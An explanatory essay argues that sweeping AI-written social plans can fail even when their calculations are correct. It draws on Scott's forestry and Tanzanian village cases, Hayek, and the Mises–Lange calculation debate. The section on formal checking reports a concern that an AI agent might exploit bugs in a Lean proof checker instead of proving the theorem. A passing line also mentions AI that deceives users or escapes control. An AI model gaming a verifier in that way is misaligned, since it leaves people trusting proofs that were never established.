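# Why sweeping AI-generated plans for society might fail even when technically sound

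## What a sweeping plan is and what makes one technically sound

A sweeping plan is a single design for changing many connected institutions of a society at about the same time. The Soviet Union's first five-year plan, which began in 1928, is an example. The state set targets for heavy industry while taking over farming and most trade, and each change depended on the others. Officials wrote the plans of the twentieth century, but advanced AI systems may soon write far more detailed ones for whole economies, legal systems or ways of living. Some governments, including that of the United Arab Emirates, already use AI in their work.

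Doubts about such plans are much older than AI. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the facts a planner needs are scattered among millions of people (the knowledge problem). The political scientist James Scott used the term "high modernism" for strong confidence that experts can redesign social life from above by scientific principles. But many historical plans failed because the planners miscalculated, lacked the computing power they needed, or lied about the results, and those failures teach little about AI. A harder question is whether a plan can fail when its calculations are right and the AI system that wrote it is honest.

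A sweeping plan leaves less of society fixed than a single policy does. A government that raises the petrol tax leaves wages, housing and the courts roughly as they were, so it can observe the tax's effects. If a government bans private cars, moves workplaces, rewrites building law and replaces the petrol tax with a land tax within three years, much less stays the same for it to compare against. How much a plan leaves fixed matters more than its size, so a moon programme is not sweeping in this sense, because it is enormous but leaves pensions and family law alone.

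A forecast also differs from a sweeping plan, because it estimates what will happen and doesn't prescribe what should. Constitutions come closest to sweeping plans, because a new one can rearrange many institutions in a day. But a constitution mostly sets out who may decide and by what procedure, leaving the outcomes to later decisions, whereas a sweeping plan specifies the outcomes. A constitution that also redistributes all farmland is partly a sweeping plan.

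### The definition of soundness

A plan is technically sound if it correctly solves the problem that its author set out to solve. In symbols, a plan x is technically sound if

W(f(x, d)) ≥ W(f(x′, d)) for every x′ in X

or, in words, if no permitted alternative scores higher. X is the set of plans that the budget, the law and physics allow, and x′ is any member of it. The data, d, are whatever the planner has on record about the society. The model, f, is an account of how society will respond: it turns a plan and the data into a predicted outcome. The objective, W, turns that outcome into a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. So the sound plan is the x that maximises W(f(x, d)).

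A hypothetical town has six bus departures an hour to divide between a hill route and a river route. The data are ticket sales, with 200 passengers an hour on the hill route and 50 on the river route. In the model, passengers arrive at random and wait, on average, half the gap between buses. The objective is to minimize total waiting time. Each route now has three buses an hour, so the average wait is 10 minutes and the total is 2,500 minutes. With four buses on the hill route and two on the river route, the average waits become 7.5 and 15 minutes, and the total falls to 200 × 7.5 + 50 × 15 = 2,250. Five and one would give 2,700. Simple arithmetic therefore confirms that four and two is the technically sound timetable.

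The pencil check confirms only that the plan is technically sound. People who build simulations distinguish verification, which is checking whether a program correctly solves its equations, from validation, which is checking whether the model is an adequate picture of the world for the purpose at hand. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) applies this distinction to economic planning. Technical soundness is entirely a matter of verification. A plan is sound relative to d, f and W, and any of the three may be wrong about the town.

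### How a sound plan can fail

Suppose that 150 pensioners an hour ride the river bus on free passes and so never appear in the ticket sales. Real demand is then 200 passengers an hour on each route. Under the new timetable they wait a total of 200 × 7.5 + 200 × 15 = 4,500 minutes, compared with 4,000 under the old one. The council's arithmetic was correct, but its plan made the town worse off because d was incomplete. Any driver on the river route could have told the council about the missing passengers.

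The model can fail even with perfect data, because people respond to the plan. Once the hill has a bus every 15 minutes, some river passengers walk to the hill stop, and some hill residents leave the car at home. The figures of 200 and 50 were accurate when the council collected them, but the new timetable made them out of date. W, the total waiting time, may also be the wrong measure. It treats every minute as equal, while the residents perhaps cared most that people without cars could reach the hospital on the river road.

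Mistakes that a council could find and fix after a small reform can become impossible to correct after a sweeping one. If the council changes only a bus timetable and sees queues, it can restore the old one within a month. But if it had also relied on the same ticket sales to sell its spare buses, close the river school and move the hospital, it would be hard to tell which change had caused the queues, and the old timetable would no longer suit the town.

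Finally, the government may not carry out the x that the AI system calculated. The council might adopt the popular half and drop the rest, add an extra bus on the mayor's street, or never hire the drivers. It might also adopt the plan in a way that makes residents feel they had no say, so they refuse to go along with it.

Fernández Salguero gives a similar list of the ways planning goes wrong: measurement error, loss of local knowledge, strategic reporting, bureaucratic delay, political capture and a misspecified model. The headings overlap, since strategic reporting, where people distort the figures they send to the planner, is both a fault in the data and a response to the plan. They are still useful because each calls for a different remedy. For example, more computing power does not correct a wrong objective.

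A good reply is that a competent AI system would know about these dangers and plan for them. It can list several possible states of the world, give each a probability, and choose the plan with the best average score, rather than rely on one set of data or one model. In the bus case, let p be the probability that the free-pass riders exist. The expected total wait is 2,250 + 2,250p minutes under the new timetable and 2,500 + 1,500p under the old, so the new one is better only if p is below one third. If p is above one third, the sound plan is to keep the old timetable.

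The reply seems right but incomplete. A system that honestly accounted for its own uncertainty might often recommend something much smaller than a sweeping plan, which is awkward for enthusiasts of such plans. But the difficulty remains, because the system can weigh only the possibilities on its list. If nobody thought of free passes, p is in effect zero, and the calculation gives the same result as before.

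The general argument can now be set down in premises.

1. A technically sound plan is the best one only relative to its data, its model and its objective.
2. The data about a whole society lack facts that matter to how the plan will work, and some of those facts are hard for anyone to record.
3. People change what they do when a plan arrives, so a model that fitted the past can stop fitting.
4. People disagree about what a good outcome is, and any single objective settles that disagreement in somebody's favour or leaves out something they value.
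5. A plan that changes many connected institutions at once makes its own errors harder to trace and to undo.
6. Governments with interests and limits of their own adopt such plans and carry them out.
7. Better AI narrows these gaps but does not close them.

Therefore a sweeping plan can fail although it is technically sound, and proof of its soundness is not enough reason to adopt it.

The first premise is true by definition. That premise and a serious problem under any one of the next five are enough to show that a sound plan *can* fail, which is a modest claim. How often such plans would fail, and whether they would do worse than the muddled institutions they replace, are empirical questions. Most of the current disagreement is over the last premise. Someone who thinks that AI will soon measure nearly everything, predict how people respond and revise a plan by the hour can accept the first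 six premises as a description of the past.

### Why soundness is a fair assumption

In 2023 it would have been natural to object that AI could not do the calculations. By December 2026 that is a poor place to make a stand. On November 20, 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. He made it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified it as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.)

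There were other successes. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the journalist Konstantin Kakaes on 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. Alpöge's proof, by contrast, took months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance.

Finding the x that maximises a stated W(f(x, d)) is a mathematical problem, so weakness at mathematics would be an odd basis for the case against AI planning. Estimating f from patchy records of human behaviour is a different skill, and proofs about prime numbers are weak evidence of it. But soundness takes the model as given, and giving the AI system the benefit of the doubt tests the argument more strictly. If even a plan with no calculation errors can fail, better calculation is not a complete remedy.

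The second assumption is that the AI system is honest. A system that deceived its users or escaped their control could ruin a society with a plan of any size, but those dangers, though serious, are a separate subject. Even if they were solved, an honest system's plan might not work. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, forcing people to make many hard-to-reverse decisions quickly. They argue that aligning AI systems, which means making them pursue the goals people intend, would not be enough to prepare for this, and that people could not always leave the decisions to future AI. They also expect AI advisers to help design better regulations and institutions. If they are right about both the pace of change and the advisers, governments would receive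 more capable advice than ever before but have less time to examine it.

### What a machine can check

The Riemann proof also has something a social plan lacks, which is independent formal checking. Lean has a small trusted program, the kernel, which must accept every proof. Because the kernel could contain a bug, users export the proof and run it through other checkers that different people wrote independently, as Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*. During 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in such checkers, and some people began to worry that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unasked, but wrote a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness. The community used it, among others, in November.

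The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that the formal statement of the hypothesis was the right one, that the code compiled, that it proved exactly that statement, and that the proof was valid. Dozens of people compiled the code themselves. All of this happened within about a day. If the proof had been wrong, the error would have done little damage beyond some disappointment.

A machine could in principle check a plan in the same sense. Given X, d, f and W in formal language, along with a suitable proof, it could confirm that no permitted alternative scores higher. That would certify only that the plan is sound. The harder part corresponds to the first of the four checks, whether the formal statement is the right one. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts in Lean and number theory could settle this by reading and discussing a short definition. For a society, the statement is the entire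 model together with the data and the objective, and careful reading cannot settle whether it is right. Some of the evidence about how people respond to a sweeping plan exists only once they are living under it. A pilot scheme in one town helps, but it tests how that town responds while the rest of the country stays as it was.

The difference affects how far anyone can reasonably rely on a result they don't understand. Written versions of Alpöge's argument ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Torres points out that the checks establish that the code proves the statement but don't explain the proof. Kakaes expected mathematicians to accept a verified proof before anyone understood it. That is reasonable, because checkers can establish that a proof is correct, which used to require understanding it. A cabinet has no such checker for a plan too long for any minister to follow.

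Simulation is the closest available option, and Fernández Salguero shows both its appeal and its limits. The study compared a simulated planner with two simulated markets in artificial economies of 150 sectors and 140 firms. It scored each on a combined measure of harm, or loss, that included unmet needs, inequality and corruption. Across ten test economies, the planner's average loss was 0.1018, against 0.2679 for the better of the two markets. The planner also outperformed the markets in five further economies held back for testing, and in five cases that a search program had selected to make it lose. Its core equations balanced almost to the limit of the computer's precision.

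Yet the way the simulation works keeps Fernández Salguero from concluding that planning works better in reality. The planner could directly use the table of what each industry needs from the others, while the firms in the markets could not. In a representative economy, about 41 per cent of sectors had no firm at all. The program also fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero, so no run could show a planner abusing its power. These are failures of validation, which verifying the equations did not reveal. They came to light because every line of the artificial economy could be inspected. A real planner starts without such a complete record, and before it can calculate anything, somebody has to sort people, land and work into categories that fit in a table.

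## How states simplify what they govern

Any table leaves out most of what its makers could have recorded. A tax roll may list a farmer's acres but not which of his fields flood. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), Scott built a theory of failed state plans on this fact. He uses "legibility" to mean how far a central authority can read and act on a society through standard categories. He thinks every modern state needs some legibility, and he set out to explain what else must be present before it leads to disaster.

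### From tax rolls to disasters

Scott starts by describing how little early modern rulers knew. In seventeenth-century France no community paid more than a third of its assessment for the main land tax, according to the historian James Collins, whom Scott cites. Officials had no reliable record of who held which land or what it yielded. When money ran short, the crown forced people to lend to it, sold offices, and lodged troops in towns, often ruining the towns. In 1686 the Marquis de Vauban proposed an annual census to Louis XIV, so that the king could review the condition of his realm in an hour without leaving his office.

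Villagers' names for one another and for the places around them suit people who know the area, but an official from elsewhere needs names that work everywhere, as Scott explains in Cato Unbound's *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010). In a village with one mill, "John the miller" identifies one man. A tax collector responsible for forty villages may have forty such Johns, so he needs surnames. Scott accounts for standard weights, land registers and official languages in much the same way.

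Officials record what serves their own purposes, which until the nineteenth century were mostly taxation, conscription and political control. When they act on the record, they change what it describes. Suppose a new land register has room for only one owner per field. The courts enforce it, the owner puts up a fence, and the neighbours lose their right to graze cattle there after the harvest. Ten years later, the register that was inaccurate when surveyors drew it up has become accurate, because the grazing right it left out no longer exists.

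Here Scott differs from Hayek, whose planners fail because they cannot gather the facts. As the political theorist Jacob Levy (2010) points out, Scott's planners reshape society until they can know it, and they often succeed well enough for their administrative purposes. So a model may fit a society only because a government has forced the society to fit the model, in which case the model's accuracy is not evidence that anyone is better off.

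In Scott's account, a full disaster requires four conditions at once. The first is administrative ordering, the work of surveyors and registrars, which gives a government the means to remake society. The second is high-modernist ideology, which makes the government want to. The third is an authoritarian state with the power to impose the design, and the fourth is a civil society too weak to resist it, perhaps because of war or economic collapse. None of these is an error of calculation, so even perfect calculation would not remove any of them.

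Legibility doesn't require high modernism, though the two are easy to confuse because high modernists are keen on tidy records. A health ministry needs standard categories to count cholera cases by district, but it can do this without grand ambitions. Scott regards such records as vital to welfare and freedom, although a government can use the same population register to pay pensions or to round up a minority. He also thinks high modernism isn't always dangerous and could encourage reform in parliamentary countries, where planners had to negotiate with organised citizens.

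Scott argues that a designed order can fail on its own terms because every formal scheme relies on informal practices that its rules leave out. When workers "work to rule", doing exactly what the manual requires and nothing more, production almost stops. A plan that suppresses people's practical knowledge therefore removes something it needs to work.

### The German forests

Scott's model case is forestry in Prussia and Saxony. From about 1765 to 1800, foresters there, worried about a shortage of wood, worked out how to predict a state forest's yield. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants through a sample plot with boxes of coloured nails, one colour for each of five sizes of tree. They marked every tree with a nail of the right colour, and Beckmann counted the leftover nails to find how many trees of each size the plot held. Other foresters calculated the volume of wood in a standard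 tree and checked the result against real ones. Their tables let an official estimate a forest's growth from his desk. The foresters aimed for the greatest possible constant volume of wood.

During the nineteenth century, foresters made the forests resemble the tables. They cleared the underbrush and planted trees of the same age in straight rows. Much of the old forest had been oak, beech and other broadleaf trees, while the new forests were largely Norway spruce or Scots pine. The first planting was a great success for timber production. It reversed the decline in the wood supply, raised the return on the land and shortened the wait before felling, though this could still be eighty years. Peasants suffered long before the trees were felled, because they lost grazing, food and medicinal plants.

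Timber production declined with the second planting. The forester Richard Plochmann, whom Scott quotes, put the loss at 20 to 30 per cent over two or three generations of pure spruce and wrote that the damage took about a century to show clearly. The first spruces had apparently been living off soil built up by the old mixed forest. Clearing away dead wood made the soil poorer, and large stands of identical trees fell more easily in storms and suited the pests that fed on them. Foresters responded with what they called forest hygiene. They put up nest boxes for birds that had lost their hollow trees, and schoolchildren tended ant colonies, but the foresters kept planting a single species.

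Better science could have corrected the foresters' mistakes about soil. A forester or AI system with today's knowledge of ecology would predict that the soil would deteriorate and could plant mixed stands. But the timber accounts left out the peasants' losses, so calculating timber more accurately would not have revealed them.

Even a forester who foresaw the decline might have planted the spruce. If he discounted the future at 3 per cent a year, a harvest eighty years after the first would be worth about 9 per cent as much to him, so losing a quarter of it would matter about as much as losing 2 per cent of the first. By that measure, the plan could be technically sound. Whether it also failed depends on how much weight one gives to people living a century later and to villagers who needed fodder at the time.

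### The Tanzanian villages

Unlike trees, farmers can object to a plan. When Tanzania became independent in 1961, most of its people lived in small, scattered settlements. Its leader, Julius Nyerere, believed that the state could provide schools, clinics, clean water and tractors only if these people moved into villages. At first he wanted them to move voluntarily and farm communally, under a policy called *ujamaa*, roughly "familyhood". In December 1973, after disappointing results, he made village living compulsory.

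The number of people in official villages rose from 2.03 million in 1973 to 13.09 million in 1976, according to Henry Mapolu, in *Tanzania*. It is less certain how many people had actually moved. Scott says at least five million, and Mapolu says as many as nine million between 1973 and 1975. Mapolu's figure is close to the entire village population in mid-1975, so it may include people who stayed where they were. In some densely settled areas, officials declared existing settlements to be planned villages.

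*State Building in a Diverse Society* (Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues, 2024) reports that people who moved usually went no further than eight kilometres. The move could still be brutal. Officials threatened to withhold famine relief from anyone who refused, and in some places the authorities burned houses to stop people from going back.

The planners assumed that traditional farming was backward and that modern farming meant tractors, permanent fields and large blocks of a single crop. Many Tanzanian farmers moved their fields from time to time and grew several crops together, such as coffee among bananas and beans. According to Scott, evidence was already mounting that some of this mixed planting was productive and good for the land. Government farm advisers kept recommending single crops in straight rows, which were also easier to inspect. Administrators liked to put villages beside main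 roads, often far from water and firewood. In a trial run in the Dodoma region in 1970, planning teams had one day per village. About 60 per cent of the new villages stood on semi-arid land unsuited to permanent cultivation, so farmers had to walk a long way to usable plots.

Communal farming collapsed first. *Agrarian Crisis and Economic Liberalisation in Tanzania* (1978) reports that, by most accounts, organised communal production had ceased by the end of 1975. Tanzania needed huge food imports from 1973 to 1975, and Nyerere remarked that the 1.2 billion shillings they cost would have bought a cow for every family. The state's grain purchases later fell sharply, from 223,000 tons of maize in 1978–79 to 105,000 tons in 1980–81, and from 52,000 tons of rice to 5,000 over the same period.

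None of these figures isolates the effect of the villages. The imports began before most people had moved, and The Citizen's *Tanzania in the 1970s* reports a severe drought in 1973 and 1974, although Mapolu cites Andrew Coulson's view that rainfall does not explain the shortages. The later decline overlapped with a war against Uganda and a debt crisis. State purchases are also a poor measure of harvests, because many growers had good reason to eat their grain or sell it on the black market. The state milling corporation paid them about a third of what consumers paid for the flour. Mapolu suspects that a kind of go-slow among farmers was the main cause.

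Carlitz and colleagues note that few studies have tried to establish villagisation's economic effect. One that did, a 2012 thesis by their co-author Philip Osafo-Kwaako, found better schooling and public services in villagised areas but lower household consumption. Villagisation probably hurt farming, but no one knows by how much.

Much of the harm came from bad technique: hasty surveys, unsuitable crops, and seed and tractors that arrived late or never. An AI system with good maps of soil and rainfall could have chosen far better sites. But even if it had placed every village perfectly, the average village had more than 1,800 people by 1977, and they would still have had to farm the nearby land more intensively. Kjaerby's *Agricultural Productivity and Surplus Production in Tanzania* attributes the stagnation of peasant output to a long-term tendency for labour to become less productive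 as people use land more intensively. Farmers would still have resented working on communal plots that rarely made a profit and that officials had planned without consulting them. Those officials would still have had reason to exaggerate how much communal planting had taken place.

The programme looks better as a way to deliver services and unite more than 120 ethnic groups. In *Engendering Villagization*, women in Lindi describe benefits from their forced move that have lasted to the present. Carlitz and colleagues used 2005 and 2008 surveys of 1,797 people to compare age groups in districts with more and less villagisation. People who had been of primary-school age during the programme identified more strongly with the nation if their district had been more heavily villagised. The effect was 0.23 standard deviations for each standard deviation of villagisation. The researchers mainly credit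 the political education in village schools.

The same age group also demanded less democratic accountability and was more likely to approve of one-party rule. This makes it harder to judge the plan by asking people whether they approve of the government that carried it out, because the plan helped shape their answers.

### Objections to Scott

The economist Paul Seabright, reviewing the book for the London Review of Books in 1999, complained that Scott tells two stories as if they were one. In the one he found compelling, planners fail because they mistake a neat appearance for a working system. During a resettlement campaign in Ethiopia, for example, one farmer had to move his well-built house about twenty feet to line it up with the others in its row.

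The more ambitious claim is that all systematic plans based on simplification are bound to fail. Seabright calls this a truism if "fail" means delivering less than enthusiasts hoped. If it means that the world would have been better off without the plan, the claim is hard to reconcile with scientific agriculture, or with the modern hygiene that drastically reduced infant mortality. He also found Scott infuriatingly coy about whether Germany would have done better without scientific forestry.

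Scott anticipated some of this. His introduction rejects any blanket case against planning, and he accepts that central direction can be the best way to explore space, control floods or stop an epidemic. He also observes that Soviet collective farms managed to grow wheat, a tough crop that needs little attention, while farm workers grew much of the country's fruit on tiny private plots.

The way Scott chose his cases is a more serious weakness. A collection of disasters, however carefully he qualifies it, cannot show how often plans go wrong. Measuring that would take a sample chosen without regard to results, including cases where all four of his conditions held and nothing terrible happened. An early draft did have a chapter on the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American regional development project, but he cut it to save space.

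Seabright gives his own example of textbook knowledge succeeding. In the early 1970s, a couple with no experience of wine-making bought a vineyard in the Languedoc and ran it on the advice of two professors. A well-known guide later compared its first declared vintage to Château Lafite. The example is a good answer to anyone who sneers at textbook knowledge, but it is weak evidence for sweeping plans because the couple were risking only their own vineyard.

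Another objection is that Scott blames the wrong condition. *A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets* compares his list to an account of a wildfire that names dry brush, drought, wind and an arsonist as if they were all the same kind of cause, with authoritarianism as the arsonist. That fits Tanzania fairly well, since a government that needed the farmers' consent could not have moved millions of them in three years. It doesn't fit the forests, where the second crop of spruce declined without any coercion. Authoritarian power seems to better explain why nobody could stop a bad plan than why the plan was bad. Even for Tanzania, Lal (2012) argues in *Self-Reliance and the State* that Scott and others make *ujamaa* look more rigid and sinister than it was, because relations between villagers and officials kept changing.

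Scott's critics also point out that illegible places are not necessarily free. Where a government knows little about the countryside, local strongmen may run it, as the economist Brad DeLong argued in a reply to Scott in Cato Unbound (2010). In the sixth century, the thugs of a landlord named Flavius Apion beat tenants who displeased him, and the emperor Justinian could not stop such private forces. Standardisation can protect tenants like these. A peasant who owes ten baskets of grain is better off if the law, rather than the landlord, fixes the size of the basket. But DeLong adds that Apion also headed Justinian's bureaucracy, and better records would have been of limited help to his tenants while he held that position.

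### Whether AI needs to simplify less

States standardised their records partly because clerks could not handle a different description of every person. The strongest argument for AI planning under Scott's theory is that this limit is disappearing. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) contrasts "thin" descriptions, which are standardised numbers without context, with "thick" ones, in which anthropologists explain what an activity means to the people involved. National income statistics, for instance, include the purchase of a house but not what having a home means to a family. Until recently only trained people could produce and interpret thick descriptions, which made them impractical for a whole country. Large language models, the AI systems that read and write text, can now do at least part of this work.

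The argument is strong when applied to Scott's own cases. A colonial farming scheme in the Shire Valley of Malawi, which he treats as a forerunner of the Tanzanian villages, assumed that all farmers wanted roughly the same crops and methods, though each household had its own mix of land, labour and needs. An AI system could interview every household in its own language and draft a different plan for each, so it would have much less need for uniform villages.

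AI could also make governments more legible to citizens. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes using it as "scrutability infrastructure", meaning tools that help people judge official material too complex to read unaided. The paper warns of manipulation, fake grassroots campaigns and unequal use of the tools.

Even a detailed record has to be simplified before it can settle a decision. Suppose an AI system has ten thousand interviews about where to build a clinic. To choose one site, it has to rank the possibilities, which means reducing the interviews to something it can compare. The simplification now happens in the calculation instead of the record, which makes it harder to find. Anyone can read a census form and notice that it has no box for people who move their fields every few years, but nobody has a list of what a language model drops when it condenses ten thousand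 interviews. Kommers and colleagues recognise part of the problem, and count preserving context and keeping several interpretations open among the challenges still to be met.

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the sociologist Marion Fourcade made a broader version of this objection in "The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism" (2023). High-tech modernism is their term for using machine learning to organise social, economic and political life. It sorts people into classes, as a bureaucracy does, and keeps adjusting to what they do, as a market does. People mostly can't see this happening, so they will find it hard to dispute a category they don't know they are in.

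A music streaming service is a mild example. Kommers and colleagues point out that it records clicks and choices but not whether someone is working or at a party. If it uses that record to recommend songs and the listener plays them, the new plays will make the record seem accurate, much as happened with the land register. Scott's theory also covers companies. He thought that large-scale capitalism standardised the world as much as states did, provided that standardising was profitable. DeLong (1999), however, in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, reads Scott's book as the final stage of the Austrian economists' long struggle against central planning.

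Some evidence suggests that government agencies filter public input even when they have asked for it. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) analyses public documents from three cases in which communities were supposed to have a say in how government uses AI. The documents included comments that fitted the agencies' categories and omitted the kinds that would have most constrained the agencies' power. The paper calls this a "legibility trap" and attributes it partly to agencies being able to account only for what they have recorded. It doesn't test whether an AI system reading the original comments would have done better. But if the paper is right about the cause, reading the comments better would not be enough, because the agency would still decide what goes on the record.

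Scott made a similar point in 1998. Officials simplify partly because they cannot handle more detail, and partly because they have no use for it. AI can help them handle much more detail, but it doesn't broaden their purposes. In the 1960s, fifteen villages in south-western Tanzania, united in the Ruvuma Development Association, set up communal enterprises on their own initiative. Nyerere said he wanted this, and he held up one of the villages as an example. When officials ordered every family to grow an acre of tobacco, the villagers protested openly that it took too much work and made no profit. The government could understand this objection without AI, but in 1968 it banned the association and seized its assets.

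## Whether computing the plan is the obstacle

Even a government with good records and good intentions has to work out what the country should produce, in what quantities and by which methods. For much of the twentieth century, a leading economic argument against socialism was that no planner could do this. Economists call this dispute the socialist calculation debate. Part of it was about computing, and if computing was the main obstacle, modern computers may already have removed it.

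### Why Mises thought planners needed prices

During the First World War, governments ran much of industry by direct order. The Viennese social scientist Otto Neurath wanted to build on this in peacetime and plan "in kind", meaning in tons, hours and numbers of flats rather than in money. After the Social Democrats came to power in Austria in 1918, his proposals had a real chance of becoming policy, according to Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024) in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*.

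The economist Ludwig von Mises, a former classmate of Neurath's, replied in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920) that such an economy could only grope in the dark. His main argument didn't depend on lazy workers or corrupt officials, and he was willing to assume, for the sake of argument, that socialism would make people unselfish.

Mises saw little difficulty in valuing consumer goods, because people could swap their rations. If one cigar regularly fetched five cigarettes, officials would know what each was worth in terms of the other. He thought production goods, such as ore, machine tools and half-finished parts, were much harder to value. A new railway, for example, uses up iron, coal and labour, but saves other amounts of coal and labour by making transport more efficient. A planner who has only these physical quantities cannot calculate whether the savings outweigh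 what the railway uses up.

Hayek gave a similar example in his introduction to *Collectivist Economic Planning* (Pierson, Mises and colleagues, 1935), the collection that brought Mises's essay to English readers. Two engineers propose different ways of meeting the same need. One method would leave the country with plenty of land but little labour for other purposes, and the other would do the reverse. The engineers cannot determine from engineering which method leaves the country with more, because that depends on what the land and labour could do elsewhere.

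Mises's argument has five premises.

1. Rational production means choosing, from the technically possible methods, the one that gives up the least of value elsewhere.
2. In an economy with long chains of intermediate products, planners can compare methods only by expressing all the inputs in a common unit.
3. That unit has to be money prices, because physical lists have no common unit and labour hours misstate costs.
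4. Production goods get meaningful prices only when separate owners buy and sell them.
5. Under socialism the state owns all production goods, so separate owners never trade them.

Therefore socialist planners cannot tell which methods of production are rational.

Mises objected to accounting in labour hours because labour varies in quality and because counting hours ignores scarce materials. If two products each take ten hours in total, but one uses twice as much of a scarce raw material, the labour accounts wrongly treat them as equally costly. He also considered having a state coal syndicate charge a state iron syndicate for coal. He thought the figure they agreed on would not be a price, because the state would own both.

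He conceded only that a society in which nothing ever changed could in theory do without calculation, because it could keep repeating what the market had last done.

### Barone's equations and Lange's planning board

The Italian economist Enrico Barone had partly answered this argument twelve years before Mises made it. In a 1908 article, which appears as an appendix to Pierson and colleagues, he imagined a Ministry of Production trying to maximize its citizens' welfare and wrote down the equations its plan would have to satisfy. There were as many equations as unknowns, and the equations were the same ones that describe free competition.

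Barone thought the ministry would still need prices. Each product in his system has an "equivalent" that matches its cost of production and is effectively a price. He argued that if the ministry charged nothing for the use of state-owned land, people would waste it. In principle, the ministry could find the equivalents by solving equations, without anyone having to trade. But he warned that solving them would involve many complications in practice. Jacek Kochanowicz, in his introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises, interprets Barone as believing it was practically impossible.

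In 1936 and 1937 the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed a way round the difficulty. People would still buy consumer goods in shops, but a Central Planning Board would set the prices of production goods, starting from any figures it liked. Managers of state enterprises would take these prices as fixed, choose the cheapest method of production, and expand output until the next unit cost as much to make as it would sell for. The board would then raise the price of any production good that ran short and lower the price of any that piled up. After enough rounds of trial and error, supply would match demand everywhere, and the board would have solved Barone's equations without writing them down.

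Lange therefore rejected Mises's fourth premise, that production goods get meaningful prices only when separate owners trade them. He held that a price must reflect scarcity, but that it doesn't matter who sets it. He agreed that planners needed proper accounting, and suggested that a socialist state should put up a statue of Mises for forcing socialists to face the problem. Hayek replied with a different objection from Mises's, that the board could never obtain the knowledge it needed.

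Thirty years later, in 1967, Lange thought that even trial and error was unnecessary. He said that if he were rewriting his essay, his answer to the critics would be "so what's the trouble?", because a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. The market now looked to him like a computing device from before the electronic age. It was slow, its prices swung back and forth and might never settle, and each swing enriched some people and impoverished others.

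Lange accepted in this essay that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer, and he expected shops to remain, although people often remember the essay as a claim that computers had made the market obsolete. He thought computers would be most useful in planning long-term investment, where today's prices are a poor guide because the investment itself will change them.

### Balancing a plan

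The simplest calculation of this kind uses the input-output table, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. Mises's two syndicates can illustrate it. Suppose that making a ton of iron uses up 2 tons of coal, and mining a ton of coal uses up 0.1 tons of iron in worn-out tools and rails. Households want 40 tons of coal and 20 tons of iron. The problem is to work out how much of each the country should produce.

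Answering "40 and 20" would leave the ironworks without coal. Let x be the list of total outputs, d the list of what households want, and A the table of inputs needed for each ton of output. Total output has to cover both what industry uses up and what households want, so

x = Ax + d, which gives x = (I − A)⁻¹d

where I is the identity matrix, the equivalent of the number 1 for tables. Here the two equations are

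coal = 2 × iron + 40
iron = 0.1 × coal + 20

and the solution is 100 tons of coal and 30 tons of iron. Of the coal, 60 tons go to the ironworks and 40 to households. Of the iron, 10 tons go to the mines and 20 to households.

A planner can also reach this answer in rounds. The 20 tons of iron for households need 40 tons of coal, and the 40 tons of coal for households need 4 tons of iron. Those extra amounts need a further 8 tons of coal and 4 of iron, and so on. The additions shrink, and the totals approach 100 tons of coal and 30 of iron. If a ton of iron took 10 tons of coal instead of 2, the additions would never shrink toward zero, because producing the coal for each ton of iron would use up a ton of iron.

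This calculation is in kind, without prices, as Neurath wanted. But the table has only one recipe for each product, so it doesn't solve the problem Mises raised, which arises when the planner has to choose between several recipes.

### Choosing a plan

In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich worked out a method, now known as linear programming, for finding the plan that scores highest on a stated objective without exceeding the available resources. The method requires all the relationships to be proportional, so that doubling the output takes twice the inputs.

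Suppose the managers of a state farm want to grow as much wheat as they can with 100 hectares of land and 160 weeks of labour. They can use two methods. The careful method takes 1 hectare and 4 weeks per ton, and the quick method takes 2 hectares and 2 weeks. If they used only the careful method, they would run out of labour at 40 tons, and if they used only the quick method, they would run out of land at 50 tons. The best plan is to grow 20 tons with the careful method and 40 tons with the quick one, which uses all the land and labour and yields 60 tons.

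The same calculation also produces prices. With one more hectare, the farm could rearrange its work and grow an extra third of a ton, while one more week of labour would add a sixth of a ton. These figures are the shadow prices of land and labour. They make a hectare worth two weeks' work, although nobody has bought or sold either.

We can also use the shadow prices to answer Hayek's question about the engineers. Suppose one engineer proposes a method that takes 1.5 hectares and 2.5 weeks per ton of wheat. At the shadow prices, its inputs are worth 0.5 + 0.42 = 0.92 tons, less than the ton it yields, so the farm should adopt it. Another engineer's method takes 3 hectares and half a week per ton. Its inputs are worth 1 + 0.08 = 1.08 tons, so the farm should reject it.

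This logically refutes the claim that production goods can have meaningful prices only where separate owners trade them. But the shadow prices depend on the objective, so the manager of a farm that grows both wheat and flax has to decide how much flax is worth a ton of wheat before calculating them.

### What became of optimal planning in the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union produced Kantorovich but never ran its economy by his method. Its planners drew up balance sheets by hand, a system that the blog post *Optimizing things in the USSR* calls "kind of a trainwreck". The state fixed 22 million prices, 460,000 wage rates and over 90 million work quotas, according to Yuri Maltsev, a former Soviet economist who wrote the foreword to the 1990 edition of Mises. Maltsev also recalls his colleague Nikolai Fedorenko joking that a fully balanced and detailed plan for the next year would take 30,000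 years to prepare, even with computers.

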